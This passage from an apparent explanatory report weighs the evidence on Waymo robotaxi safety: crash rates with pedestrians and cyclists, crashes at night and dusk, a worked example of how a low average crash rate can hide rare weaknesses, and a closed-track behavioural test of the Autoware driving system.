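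The pedestrian figure is the best real-world evidence that Waymo handles hidden pedestrians better than the average driver does. It presumably includes crashes with pedestrians who stepped out from behind vehicles, although Waymo does not report these separately. It doesn't show that the cars slow down early enough, because quick braking could produce much of the same reduction. The cyclist result is less certain. Teoh and colleagues found three reportable crashes with cyclists, compared with about two and a half expected at human crash rates. These numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction.

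There is less evidence about the effects of light and weather. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that compared 2,100 crashes involving automated or driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. The automated group was less likely to crash in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. Low light could plausibly impair cameras. The study combined driverless cars with systems that a human must supervise, so its results may not apply to current robotaxis.

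In the IIHS analysis, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Waymo's cars may have more trouble at night, or they may do more of their driving then, as taxis often do. Nobody has published the mileage by time of day needed to tell which. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and the cities in Waymo's comparison get little or no snow.

### Why a low average can hide a rare weakness

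A crash rate is an average over miles, and most miles are ordinary. Let f be the share of miles that involve an unfamiliar hazard. Then

overall rate = (1 − f) × rate on ordinary miles + f × rate on unfamiliar miles.

An 82% reduction in injury crashes is compatible with a serious weakness in rare situations, as an example with invented inputs shows. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves an unfamiliar hazard, and that on those miles human drivers have 100 injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 1,000. These hazards would add only 0.01 crashes per million miles to the overall human rate and 0.1 to the robotaxi rate. If the rates on ordinary miles were 3.76 and 0.57, the overall rates would be 3.77 and 0.67, which are the figures Waymo publishes.

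Waymo argues that its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it regularly meets challenging situations such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car. If its cars could not handle these situations, its crash rates would be higher. The argument is good when applied to hidden hazards, which are common enough to affect the average crash rate, but much weaker for hazards that the fleet meets once a year.

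Flood restrictions and remote assistance also prevent some crashes that unfamiliar hazards would otherwise cause. They are part of what makes the service safe, so its crash rate measures the safety of the whole operation, not of the learned policy alone.

Many failures also do not appear in the injury figures. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes, but caused no known injuries. The comparison also excludes the freeway failures because it covers only surface streets. Teoh and colleagues themselves warn that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a system "safe", partly because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

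A direct test of behaviour could fill some of this gap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a closed track at the University of Michigan. It demonstrated only 6 of the 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. They also found unsafe scenarios that nobody had previously identified for that system. That crash rate isn't evidence about Waymo's safety, but the same kind of test on a commercial robotaxi would probably reveal more about how it handles unfamiliar hazards than another 100 million miles of ordinary driving.
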